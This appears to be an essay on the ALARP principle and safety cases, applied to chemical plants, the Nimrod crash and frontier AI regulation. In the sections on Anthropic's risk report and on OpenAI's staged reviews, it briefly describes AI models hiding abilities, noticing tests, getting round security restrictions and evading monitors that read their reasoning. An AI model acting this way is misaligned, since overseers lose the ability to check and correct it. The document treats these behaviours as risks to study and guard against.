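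Miller's mathematical argument in the paper is partly right. It holds that an analyst should average over every plausible value of the risk instead of using a central estimate, and that very high values then dominate the average. Miller concludes that once the error exceeds a factor of ten, the analysis makes every safeguard mandatory, but that does not follow in general. Suppose the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), with a 10% chance that the true risk is at least ten times the central estimate. The average is then about five times the central estimate. With a 10% chance that the true risk is at least a hundred times the central estimate, the average is about 640 times that estimate. Wide uncertainty can therefore greatly increase what a duty holder must spend, but not without limit.

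### Both readings applied to one AI safeguard

Suppose an AI developer sells access to a model that can answer advanced questions in biology. The worst credible outcome is that a customer uses it to make and release a pathogen that kills 1,000 people. The developer already trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and screens requests automatically. It is now considering identity checks for customers who want detailed help with biology. The checks would cost £10 million a year and halve p, the yearly chance of an attack, which experts put anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. These figures match those of the earlier invented accident. The developer has set its tolerable limit at 1 in 100,000.

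On the target-risk reading, the developer's duty depends entirely on p. If the developer's own team puts p at 1 in a million, the risk is already below the limit and the developer need not introduce the checks, even if they cost only £5,000. But if the team puts p at 1 in 10,000, the risk is too high. The checks would reduce it only to 1 in 20,000, so the developer would have to find further measures as well, whatever they cost.

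On the precautionary reading, the developer traces the path from a customer's request to the deaths and examines the controls along it. It could eliminate the threat by removing the ability from the model, if the model would still be useful without it. Otherwise, the developer should introduce the identity checks unless it can show that their cost is grossly disproportionate, because, unlike the existing controls, they do not depend on recognising a dangerous question.

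To show that, the developer needs a value for p. If its estimate is well supported, it can use the ordinary formula, with the same value per death and disproportion factor as before. If not, one possible rule is to use the highest estimate that a competent expert would defend, which here is 1 in 100. The developer would then have to spend up to £100 million a year.

| Yearly cost of the checks | Developer's estimate of p | Required on the target-risk reading? | Required by precaution if the estimate is well supported? | Required by precaution if it is not? |
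|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| £10 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | No | No | Yes |
| £10 million | 1 in 10,000 | Yes, or something better | No | Yes |
| £200 million | 1 in 10,000 | Yes, or something better | No | No |

Precaution is stricter than a risk target when a safeguard is cheap and the estimated risk is already below the limit, because precaution still requires the safeguard. HSE's version of ALARP also requires it in that case.

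The target-risk reading can be stricter when a model's risk is above the limit and the safeguard is expensive, because cost is no excuse for missing the target. Robinson and Francis could reply that such a model might be prohibitively dangerous and have to be withdrawn. But deciding whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths is prohibitively dangerous means deciding how much risk is tolerable.

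### What precaution still has to estimate

The precautionary reading is most useful for the cases in the last column of the table. The developer must pay for the £10 million checks unless it can show that p is below 1 in 1,000, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that p is at least that high. An upper limit on a probability is usually easier to defend than a precise figure.

The limit still matters. If one respected expert put p at 1 in 10, the most the developer had to spend would rise from £100 million to £1 billion.

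The choice of worst outcome matters just as much. If the worst credible attack would kill a million people instead of 1,000, the £100 million ceiling becomes £100 billion. Calling an attack "credible" also involves judging its likelihood. Miller cites official guidance under which an offshore operator should foresee a helicopter hitting its platform but not an airliner. An airliner crash is possible, but the necessary combination of events is so unlikely that the guidance leaves it out. Engineers can make that judgement without writing down a number because they know a good deal about aircraft. AI developers have much less experience to draw on when deciding which disasters to leave out.

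Miller would also let an analyst exclude an accident that requires several independent failures, if the analyst shows that the failures are independent. This would be difficult to show for the biology model, because a question disguised well enough to get past the automatic screening may also get past the model's training to refuse.

Someone also has to estimate how much a safeguard would reduce the risk. The example assumes that identity checks would halve the chance of an attack. If they would reduce it by only 1%, the developer would have to spend at most £2 million, even with p at 1 in 100, and could refuse the £10 million checks. A developer can at least test whether its checks catch people with false documents, but it can't run an experiment to find out how many people want to attack.

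It is less clear whether precaution would make verdicts more consistent. Robinson says nobody in a risk workshop agrees about likelihood, but people may also disagree about which controls are reasonable. Robinson and Francis describe a workshop on a tunnel under Gold Coast airport in which about 54 participants from several jurisdictions agreed. A fairer test would be to give the same problem to several separate workshops, as the ASSURANCE project did with the ammonia plant, and see whether they chose the same controls.

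## Using the test to justify a design already chosen

The teams that assessed the ammonia plant disagreed in good faith. A company may instead run the ALARP test after it has decided what to build, when it needs the design to pass. It then lists the alternatives, prices each one as a late change, and finds that they all cost grossly more than they are worth. Every calculation may be correct, even though the company never considered a safer design while switching to one was still cheap.

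### How waiting raises the price

In the opening example, the valve cost £60,000 and the disproportion factor was 3, so the plant had to buy it. That was the price for a plant still being designed.

Suppose the owner first considers the valve once the plant is running. Fitters would then have to drain and cut the pipework, raising the cost to £600,000, including £400,000 of production lost while they work. The valve would prevent no more deaths than before, so the owner may refuse it even with a disproportion factor of 10.

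Doing the work during planned maintenance, as HSE expects where possible, would avoid the lost production and cut the price to £200,000.

| When the owner considers the valve | Cost | Benefit | Required at a factor of 3? | Required at a factor of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the drawing board | £60,000 | £36,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Once built, in a special shutdown | £600,000 | £36,000 | No | No |
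| Once built, in a planned shutdown | £200,000 | £36,000 | No | Yes |
| Ten years later, in a planned shutdown | £200,000 | £18,000 | No | No |

In the last row the benefit has halved because the plant has only ten years left to run. At a factor of 3, the owner could by then refuse the valve even if it still cost £60,000.

Excusing the owner of the finished plant makes good economic sense because the valve, at £600,000, costs about £33 million per death averted. The HSE guidance *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions* accepts that an existing plant may lawfully be more dangerous than a new one. Inspectors may consider the extra cost of fitting a measure late, the danger to its installers and how long the plant will keep running.

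This is fair to an owner who bought the plant before the valve existed, but too generous to one who could have fitted it for £60,000 and chose not to consider it. HSE's passage on existing plant does not distinguish between them, so an owner who knows this has a reason to delay asking whether to fit the valve.

HSE's main answer is to make companies start with the safest option and work down while they are still designing the plant. For a new high-hazard site, HSE wants the company to show that it chose the lowest-risk option or explain why it did not. The risk should also be no higher than at the best comparable existing site.

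HSE encourages inspectors to step in before a company has chosen a concept, but at that stage they can usually only give advice. HSE has no formal power to halt some designs, so its inspectors have to persuade the company by warning of trouble once the plant opens. Designers also have no general duty to record the options they rejected, although HSE finds it hard to see how anyone could show that a risk was ALARP without mentioning them.

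The evidence for studying design options early is mostly about cost. In *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration*, Rushton and Finch (2018) observe from their work as safety consultants that designing out a problem at the first opportunity is often cheaper than dealing with it once the design is established. They don't measure how many accidents this prevents.

Even an early study takes some choices as given. Rushton and Finch say a regulator should not generally try to rule out all but the safest technology. A company that has chosen a chemical process therefore asks what more it can do to make that process safe, although it may have to add safeguards if it chose poorly. HSE likewise says it could not reject a design if the "very essence or ethos of the business" depended on it, but expects such cases to be rare.

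An AI developer could try to use this exception often. It could say that its business is selling a model that answers questions on any subject, including advanced biology, and that the only question is how to make such a model safer. A regulator could reply that a model that knew less about viruses would serve most customers equally well.

### Reverse ALARP

An owner can also use the same arithmetic to justify removing a safeguard. Suppose the owner did fit the valve, and it breaks after ten years. A new one costs £60,000. It would bring a benefit of £18,000 over the plant's final ten years, so with a factor of 3 the owner has to spend at most £54,000. On the formula alone, the owner could leave the valve broken.

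In its guidance for the offshore industry, HSE calls this a "reverse ALARP" argument and rejects it. The plant must still meet good practice, and the owner's decision to fit the valve suggests that it was reasonably practicable. At high-hazard sites, HSE regards any relaxation of safeguards as exceptional. It might allow one if new evidence showed that a substance was far less toxic than people thought, or if far fewer people were now at risk.

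HSE therefore requires an owner whose valve has broken to replace it, but may excuse the owner of an otherwise identical plant that never had a valve from fitting one. An economist would call this inconsistent, because the money buys the same amount of safety in both cases. But without the rule, owners could let one safeguard after another lapse as a plant neared the end of its life.

The rule may also make a company hesitate to try a safeguard that it expects it cannot later remove. This matters for AI because developers experiment with new safeguards, and some turn out to be useless. HSE's general principles allow a company to change its safeguards in new circumstances if the risk remains ALARP. A developer could replace a weak filter with a better one on that basis, but a competitor's decision to drop its own filter would be a poor reason to do the same.

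HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* (2003), by Gadd and colleagues at the Health and Safety Laboratory, also covers reverse ALARP. They searched the literature for criticisms of risk assessment and collected 26 case studies of mistakes that HSE had encountered. One of the mistakes was carrying out an assessment to justify a decision already made.

Several of the other practices make it easier to justify a design already chosen. A company can reuse a generic assessment, consider only one activity at a time, leave out the employees who know how the work is really done, or file the results and do nothing with them. The case studies show that companies do these things but not how often, because HSE did not pick the cases at random.

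### The Nimrod safety case

The best-documented example comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct near one of the tanks. The danger came from the original design and later modifications, including the one that allowed refuelling in flight.

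The Nimrod had been flying for about 30 years before anyone wrote its safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared most of it between 2001 and 2005 for a project team at the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

The analysts listed a hazard covering the part of the aircraft where the fire probably began, but rated it improbable despite the Nimrods' long history of fuel leaks. BAE Systems presented its work as finished without making clear to its customer that about 40% of the hazards were still marked as open and another 30% as unclassified. The project team did not examine the work properly, and QinetiQ endorsed it without reading the key reports.

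Haddon-Cave's main explanation was that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for so long. They treated the safety case as paperwork and box-ticking to document what they already believed. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the Ministry, which had shifted attention from airworthiness to budgets.

A better safety case could have saved the crew. The analysts could have found the dangerous duct, and Haddon-Cave described their work as the best opportunity to prevent the accident. Their 30-year delay in starting explains only part of the failure. It made changes to the aircraft more expensive and gave everyone a long safety record to trust, but the analysts could still have checked how often fuel leaked.

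Haddon-Cave's review proposed shorter documents called "risk cases", written by the people who operate the equipment. It did not recommend abolishing safety cases. The Ministry later considered and rejected risk cases.

### Reassurance without information

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks safety cases encourage this kind of failure. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that confirmation bias leads people who set out to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is, and to discount evidence that it isn't. In a hazard analysis, the same people look for ways the system could cause an accident. Leveson also found little scientific evidence about whether safety cases work better than other kinds of regulation.

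ALARP can add to the bias toward a design already chosen. Its final step is to show that no further risk reduction is reasonably practicable, and the duty holder saves money if that is true. Someone who has spent two years on a design may also sincerely believe it.

Drew Rae and Rob Alexander describe a related problem in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017), which is that some safety activities make people more confident without providing much information about actual safety. Suppose a company's directors think there is a 90% chance that their plant is safe, and they commission a type of review that approves 99% of safe plants but also 95% of dangerous ones. Approval should raise their confidence only to about 90.4%. If the review approved just 10% of dangerous plants, approval should raise it to about 99%, although the certificate could look identical in both cases.

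In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), Rae and David Provan distinguish what organisations do in the name of safety from what prevents harm. A company may keep filling in a form because the form satisfies its managers, customers or regulator, whether or not it prevents injuries. This ritual compliance doesn't require dishonesty, since each person may assume that somebody else uses the form.

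Rushton and Finch describe a chemical industry site whose safety report was circulated only to the company's safety manager and the control room. They ask how the directors could have approved arguments that they apparently never received. They compare many safety reports to a heap of bricks thrown into a river by someone who was supposed to build a bridge. The reports contain plenty of data sheets and diagrams, but don't explain why these make the site safe.

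The law is meant to discourage companies from using the test to justify a design they have already chosen. Section 40 of the 1974 Act puts the burden of proof on the company, and Rushton and Finch advise companies to prepare their proof before any accident.

The burden of proof gives a company a strong reason to produce a document, but a weaker reason to make it an honest inquiry. A document written as a legal defence will naturally favour the company. Few companies have to defend theirs in court, and usually only after an accident. The burden would be more useful if companies also had to state what each rejected safeguard would have cost when they could first have adopted it. The owner of the plant, for example, would have to report the earlier cost of £60,000 as well as the £600,000.

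Another remedy is to make the writers of a safety case argue against it. A defeater is a reason a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is sound. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein propose building an argument by listing its defeaters and eliminating them one by one. Bloomfield and Rushby make defeaters central to Assurance 2.0, their method for safety cases, partly to counter confirmation bias.

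Suppose the owner claims that the valve is not reasonably practicable because it costs £600,000. Possible defeaters are that fitting it during planned maintenance would cost less, that a smaller valve would work nearly as well, and that the estimate came from a manager who opposed the valve. If the owner can't rule these out, the claim fails. An inspector can also see at once whether the list omits an obvious objection.

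The evidence for this remedy is mostly worked examples and practitioners' accounts. These show that teams can find gaps in their arguments by looking for defeaters, but not that their systems have fewer accidents. Teams also still choose which defeaters to list, and they can pick ones that are easy to answer.

### Safety cases for finished models

Several AI developers have adopted safety cases or plan to. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that most research on AI safety cases treats them as something to write after training a model. The developer tests the model, fails to find a dangerous ability and argues that it is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues call this insufficient by the standards of any other safety-critical industry. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that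 test flights provide only part of the evidence.

Supporters of AI safety cases often cite the method's record in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is relevant only if AI developers also adopt the techniques behind it. In those industries, work on the safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. They warn that without this practice, safety cases for AI could become "paper safety", their term for documents that rubber-stamp a decision. They don't accuse researchers of intending this outcome, and they acknowledge that the tests are rigorous.

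In Feakins and colleagues' version, a developer would also have to justify its choices before and during training. It might remove material about weapons from the training data. Its managers might ask whether a new design's better performance is worth the loss of oversight when more of its reasoning is hidden. They sketch such an argument for two dangers, a model that deceives its developers and one that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction. For each, Feakins and colleagues want evidence from development, release and the period after release.

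Waiting could cost much more for AI than for the valve. Suppose a developer could remove dangerous biology from its training data for £5 million before training the model. If it waited until afterwards, it would have to train a new model, at a total cost of £205 million. Suppose also that the filtering would halve the yearly chance, p, of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and that the model will be in use for one year. With the same value per death and disproportion factor as in the earlier AI examples, the developer must spend up to £10 billion × p.

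| Estimate of p | Most the developer must spend | Filter before training, £5 million | Filter and retrain, £205 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | £1 million | Not required | Not required |
| 1 in 1,000 | £10 million | Required | Not required |
| 1 in 100 | £100 million | Required | Not required |

Once the model exists, the test no longer requires the filtering, even at the highest of the experts' estimates. The developer could honestly report that it had considered filtering and found the cost grossly disproportionate.

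Feakins and colleagues come close to this mistake in one of their examples. They say that a developer can't completely design out a model's knowledge of weapons because the training data is so large, and then move on to training the model to refuse dangerous requests. But ALARP also requires partial measures. A filter that caught most of the dangerous material might be worth adding even if some got through.

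They also suggest that a developer might use ALARP to justify releasing a model when reducing risk further would be grossly disproportionate. If the developer considers those reductions only after training, the test could become the rubber stamp they warn about.

Some late assessment is unavoidable, because developers discover some of a model's abilities only by testing it. Developers can also add some safeguards to a finished model fairly easily, such as a filter on its answers, whereas engineers can't easily add a wall to a finished reactor. Feakins and colleagues accept tests before release but think the safety argument relies on them too heavily.

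AI developers also get another chance to add a rejected safeguard sooner than plant owners do. A chemical plant may run for decades, but a leading developer soon trains another model, and the filter is cheap to add again until that training starts. A regulator could require the developer to list every safeguard it had rejected as too late and to reconsider each one before the next training run. A developer that rejected the same safeguard as too late for three models in a row would need to explain why it had not acted earlier.

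### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic let outside reviewers from METR examine its case that its models were safe enough. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities and assesses developers' claims about risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has several features that critics of safety cases ask for. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, sets out eight numbered claims so that readers can challenge each one separately. One claim is that Anthropic has considered the right dangers. The section also lists ways the argument could be wrong. For example, models might be better at hiding their abilities than Anthropic believes, or might realise more often that they are being tested. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review is hardly independent.

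Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

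The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the published report would have formed too favourable a view. This supports independent challenge only when the challenger can see more than the company publishes.

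Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they were still judging evidence that Anthropic had selected. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. Akinai (2026), in the Japanese news site *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*, reports that from October, six METR staff could use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team, and that the company had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. But it could still remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers were free to state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative,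 saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR did list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

Earlier reviews show that outside challenge can lead a company to change a document. Anthropic revised a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 between February and March 2026, while METR (2026) was reviewing it, and METR then reviewed the new version. In May, METR again expected Anthropic to revise a published report, this time on the danger of models automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) allowed for the expected changes and still found the report's argument inadequate. METR objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that models would greatly speed up research before they could do all of it.

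However, a better report does not make a model safer. The main reviews of the August report appeared in October and November, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came nearly four months after 15 July, and a warning threshold is of little use if a company learns so late that it may have crossed it.

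METR was also answering a different question from the one an ALARP inspector would ask. Anthropic's eight claims concern how likely harm is, how well its safeguards would work and whether it has considered the right dangers. A company could show convincingly that its risk was low and still have left out a cheap safeguard, so an inspector would also want to know which safeguards Anthropic had rejected, when it first considered each one and what each would have cost.

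Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, doubts that outsiders can currently verify much. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. Cotra would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as possible. This would reduce confirmation bias, because the investigators would no longer start from the company's argument.

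Publication would also help people judge the investigators. If an evaluator reports only a general verdict, outsiders can't tell whether it was thorough or too friendly to the company. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, endorsed it and made it look stronger than it was. METR's reviews are more informative because METR gave its reasons and disagreed with its host in public. But most of the evidence behind the November assessment remains secret, so outsiders still have to take some of METR's judgement on trust.

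## AI models that change after they are assessed

METR's reviews described the models Anthropic had in July 2026, but Anthropic had newer ones by the time METR published its findings. An ALARP judgment applies to a system as it was when it was assessed. This matters little for a chemical works that changes little from year to year. But an AI developer may retrain a model, connect it to new software and open it to millions more people within a few months, and any of these changes could make the judgment wrong.

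### The design basis

The design basis is the fixed set of conditions and faults that engineers design a system to withstand and assess it against. For a nuclear reactor, it includes equipment failures, fires, floods and earthquakes. British assessors normally include natural hazards as rare as once in 10,000 years and faults inside the plant as rare as once in 100,000 years. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) contrasts design basis analysis, which is generally conservative, with probabilistic analysis, which comes closer to a best estimate of the risk.

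ALARP judgments depend on the design basis because it affects how much a further safeguard seems to be worth. Suppose the worst flood in a plant's design basis is 6 metres and its sea wall is 7 metres high. Raising the wall to 10 metres would seem to prevent almost nothing, so the cost looks grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a new survey shows that 9-metre floods are possible, the same extension might prevent a disaster, even though the plant and the price of the work haven't changed.

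Something similar happened at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Its original design assumed a tsunami of about 3 metres, and its owner, TEPCO, later raised that estimate to about 6. In 2008 a trial calculation for TEPCO gave a height of nearly 16 metres. TEPCO asked for further study and had not built stronger defences by 2011, when a tsunami of roughly 15 metres flooded the site.

Writing down the design basis also helps operators recognise when their safety case no longer applies. Under a British nuclear site licence, the safety case must identify the conditions and limits that safety depends on, and an operator that goes beyond them can't rely on the earlier judgment. An AI developer would need a similar record of the model version, its standing instructions, its tools and permissions, its expected users and the safeguards around it. The record would also need to cover assumptions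 about the outside world, such as which other models an attacker could use.

### How older industries keep judgments current

In 1974, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The operators had removed a cracked reactor and connected the ones on either side of it with a temporary pipe, but nobody had properly calculated whether the assembly could withstand the forces on it. Change control is meant to prevent such accidents by requiring operators to assess a modification before they carry it out.

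British law combines change control with reviews at fixed intervals:

| Procedure | Longest interval | What triggers it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Change control at a nuclear site | None | Any proposed modification or experiment that may affect safety |
| Periodic safety review of a nuclear site | Usually 10 years | The regulator may ask for a review |
| Review of a major-hazard site's safety report | 5 years | A major accident, new facts or technical knowledge, or a proposed change that could significantly affect the danger |

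Nuclear operators classify each modification by its importance to safety. They may have to divide an important modification into stages, and the regulator can forbid them from starting the next stage without its consent.

Reviews at fixed intervals can find problems that change control misses. A plant may age, people may build houses closer to it, or many small modifications may add up to a large one. Scientists may also learn something new about an old danger. ONR expects operators reviewing an older facility to compare its safeguards with modern good practice, including standards introduced after it was built.

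AI developers have begun to adopt both kinds of review. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of tests as a usual part of developers' policies, for example during training and before and after release. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. These triggers resemble those for a chemical site, but the fixed review is ten times as frequent.

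### What changes around a deployed model

A chemical plant's safety report covers fixed equipment, whereas a deployed AI model is only one part of a larger system, and several companies may be changing the other parts.

| What changes | Example | Earlier judgment it could invalidate |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The developer trains the model further to improve its programming | Tests found that the model could not carry out a cyberattack |
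| Instructions | The developer instructs the model to keep going until it finishes a task | The model usually stops when it meets an obstacle |
| Tools | A customer connects the model to a web browser | The model can harm people only through what it tells its user |
| Permissions | The model may now send emails without asking | A person checks every action |
| Users | The developer launches the model in a country with a less widely used language | The model refuses nearly all dangerous requests, as measured in English |
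| The surrounding world | Researchers find a flaw in the software that isolates the model | The model cannot reach the internet |

The language example reflects a known weakness. Ziosi and colleagues report that current models tend to be less safe in languages with little training data. They also note that methods for making a model "unlearn" a harmful ability suppress it in most situations, but that users can restore it with further training or clever prompts. A safety case that relied on unlearning would therefore need to be reassessed whenever anyone retrained the model.

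A new judgment is needed only when a change affects something the safety argument depends on, and many changes do not. A new layout for the chat window would normally make no difference. Faster computer chips would matter if the argument assumed that people could review the model's actions as it worked.

Changes in the cost of safety measures also matter. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's safety monitoring at 20% during development. If a smaller developer had rejected such monitoring as too expensive and a later method needed only 2% extra computing, the developer would have to reconsider, even if its model had not changed.

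ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, gives an idea of how fast AI models change. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle environment and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup. By comparison, a chemical site that completed its safety report in March 2026 would not have its next fixed review until 2031.

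The test does not measure dangerous abilities, and the improvement came from new models, which developers can assess separately. But new models may also make the safeguards on old ones less effective. A filter that could stop anything people tried in March might not stop what they could do in November with help from a better model.

GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Changing the software around a model can therefore greatly improve its results without retraining, so a safety case that records only the model's version would miss an important change.

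### Shifting baselines

Repeated assessments may miss a growing risk if each one uses the previous one as its baseline. Ziosi and colleagues, citing Alaga and Chen (2025), call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Developers use their own last model, a competitor's model, human performance or some earlier state of the world as the baseline.

Competitors' models are an especially unstable baseline. If two companies each allow themselves slightly more risk than the other's latest model poses, both can keep increasing risk without breaking their own rules. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

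Comparison with existing systems can be a strict test. European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good", under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the best existing ones. A railway that followed this rule could not become gradually more dangerous. Risk builds up when developers allow a small increase with each change and then treat the result as the new starting point.

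Suppose an AI developer replaces its model several times a year, and releases a new model if it adds no more than 20% to the yearly chance, p, of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The first model has a p of 1 in 2,000, and each later model adds the full 20%. The developer is considering the identity checks from the earlier example, which cost £10 million a year. Because they halve p, it must again spend up to £10 billion × p on them.

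The developer could apply the formula to the whole risk or, by mistake, only to the risk that the latest model adds.

| Release | Total p | Most it must spend, counting the whole risk | Most it must spend, counting only the added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 in 2,000 | £5 million | No earlier model |
| After 1 replacement | 1 in 1,667 | £6 million | £1 million |
| After 4 replacements | 1 in 965 | £10.4 million | £1.7 million |
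| After 10 replacements | 1 in 323 | £31 million | £5.2 million |
| After 14 replacements | 1 in 156 | £64 million | £10.7 million |

If a developer counts the whole risk, ALARP requires the checks from the fourth replacement. A developer that counts only the added risk would not introduce them until the fourteenth. By then, an attack is almost 13 times as likely as at the start, though every model would have passed the company's release policy.

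Defenders of marginal comparisons reasonably argue that a company saves few lives by withholding its model if criminals can already get the same help from a competitor's. A marginal estimate is therefore useful for judging whether a particular release makes things worse. But it can't show whether the risk is tolerable or whether the company has taken every reasonably practicable precaution.

A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring developers to compare each model with a fixed reference point, such as a model from January 2026, as well as with the previous model, and to report the total risk each time. Nobody can measure p precisely enough to fill in the table with real figures, but a developer could still report that each of its last six models was somewhat better at assisting an attack than the one before.

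### Safety cases that update themselves

Some safety engineers propose dynamic safety cases, which software partly updates from monitoring data. The developer attaches a measurable indicator and a limit to each important claim. When an indicator crosses its limit, the software marks the claim and every conclusion that depends on it as doubtful, and someone must decide whether the system may keep running.

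Suppose a developer claims in its safety case that a filter blocks at least 95% of dangerous requests. The developer could send the filter 200 test requests a day and count how many it blocks. It would probably detect a fall from 95% to 90% within a few days, whereas a scheduled review might not detect it until months later.

It works less well for catastrophes, the risk that matters most. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe doubled from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, the chance of a decade without one would fall only from about 99% to 98%, so a clean record would be little help in detecting the change. The developer therefore has to monitor warning signs, such as attempts to get round a restriction, and assume that these rise and fall with the danger.

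That assumption may fail when the model changes. Ziosi and colleagues warn that monitoring signals can degrade as models and users adapt to each other, so an indicator could trigger false alarms or fail to trigger when it should. Some monitors rely on a model's written reasoning, and a new version might write less of it down. An AI developer therefore has to recheck its monitors when it updates a model, whereas replacing a boiler does not usually affect the accuracy of the pressure gauge.

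A dynamic safety case also updates only the claims its authors thought to include. Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit frontier AI, because engineers designed the method for mature systems and it cannot rule out unknown risks. Frequent updates could worsen this problem by making an incomplete argument look up to date. Data about the model won't show that another company has invented a better safeguard, so someone still has to look for new measures.

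### Limits agreed in advance

Developers could instead agree with a regulator in advance on which changes they may make without a new assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration already does this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and how the changes would affect safety. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking approval again. A change outside the plan generally needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

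For a frontier model, the limits might allow further training as long as scores on certain dangerous-capability tests stayed below set levels. They might also allow new customers but no new tools. This would let a developer fix small problems quickly and reserve assessors' time for larger changes.

Setting the limits is easier for a device that reads X-rays, because it has one purpose and a fairly stable group of users. The developer of a general-purpose model has to anticipate which properties matter. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A plan that limited only the model's knowledge of biology and hacking would have allowed the increase in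 persistence.

Permitted changes can also combine. If four changes each increase the risk by 30%, and their effects multiply, together they nearly triple it. The limits therefore have to apply to the total difference from the last fully assessed version, or the baseline will shift again.

### OpenAI's staged reviews and its 2026 pause

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026).

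| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated computing environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by employees | On real work, with access to the internet and company systems | Training the model to behave as intended, automatic filters, monitoring |
| Public release | With outside people and organisations | The same training and filters, plus investigation of misuse afterwards |

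Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI publishes three-stage safeguards for AI in development* (2026) reports that OpenAI regards the start of employee use as a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. Before employees start using the model, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get round security restrictions and whether monitors can detect unsafe behaviour. It also replays records of earlier programming work to see how the new model would act. Because a change in the model's surroundings triggers these checks, they can catch a new danger even when the weights stay the same.

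In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents during the research stage too, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can easily be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

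Reviews between stages still miss problems that appear only in use. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave some employees access to a model that could work on a task for a long time. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not revealed, but the limited trial kept these failures away from the public. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, and improved the model's training and monitoring before restoring it.

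Staged reviews also cover little of what changes within a stage. After public release, the model might gain a million users, a new payment tool and permission to act without asking, all while staying in the same stage. OpenAI's six-monthly reports and its rule about new integrations cover part of this gap, but they rely on the company to notice that an integration has increased the risk, and it may not know what its customers have connected to the model.

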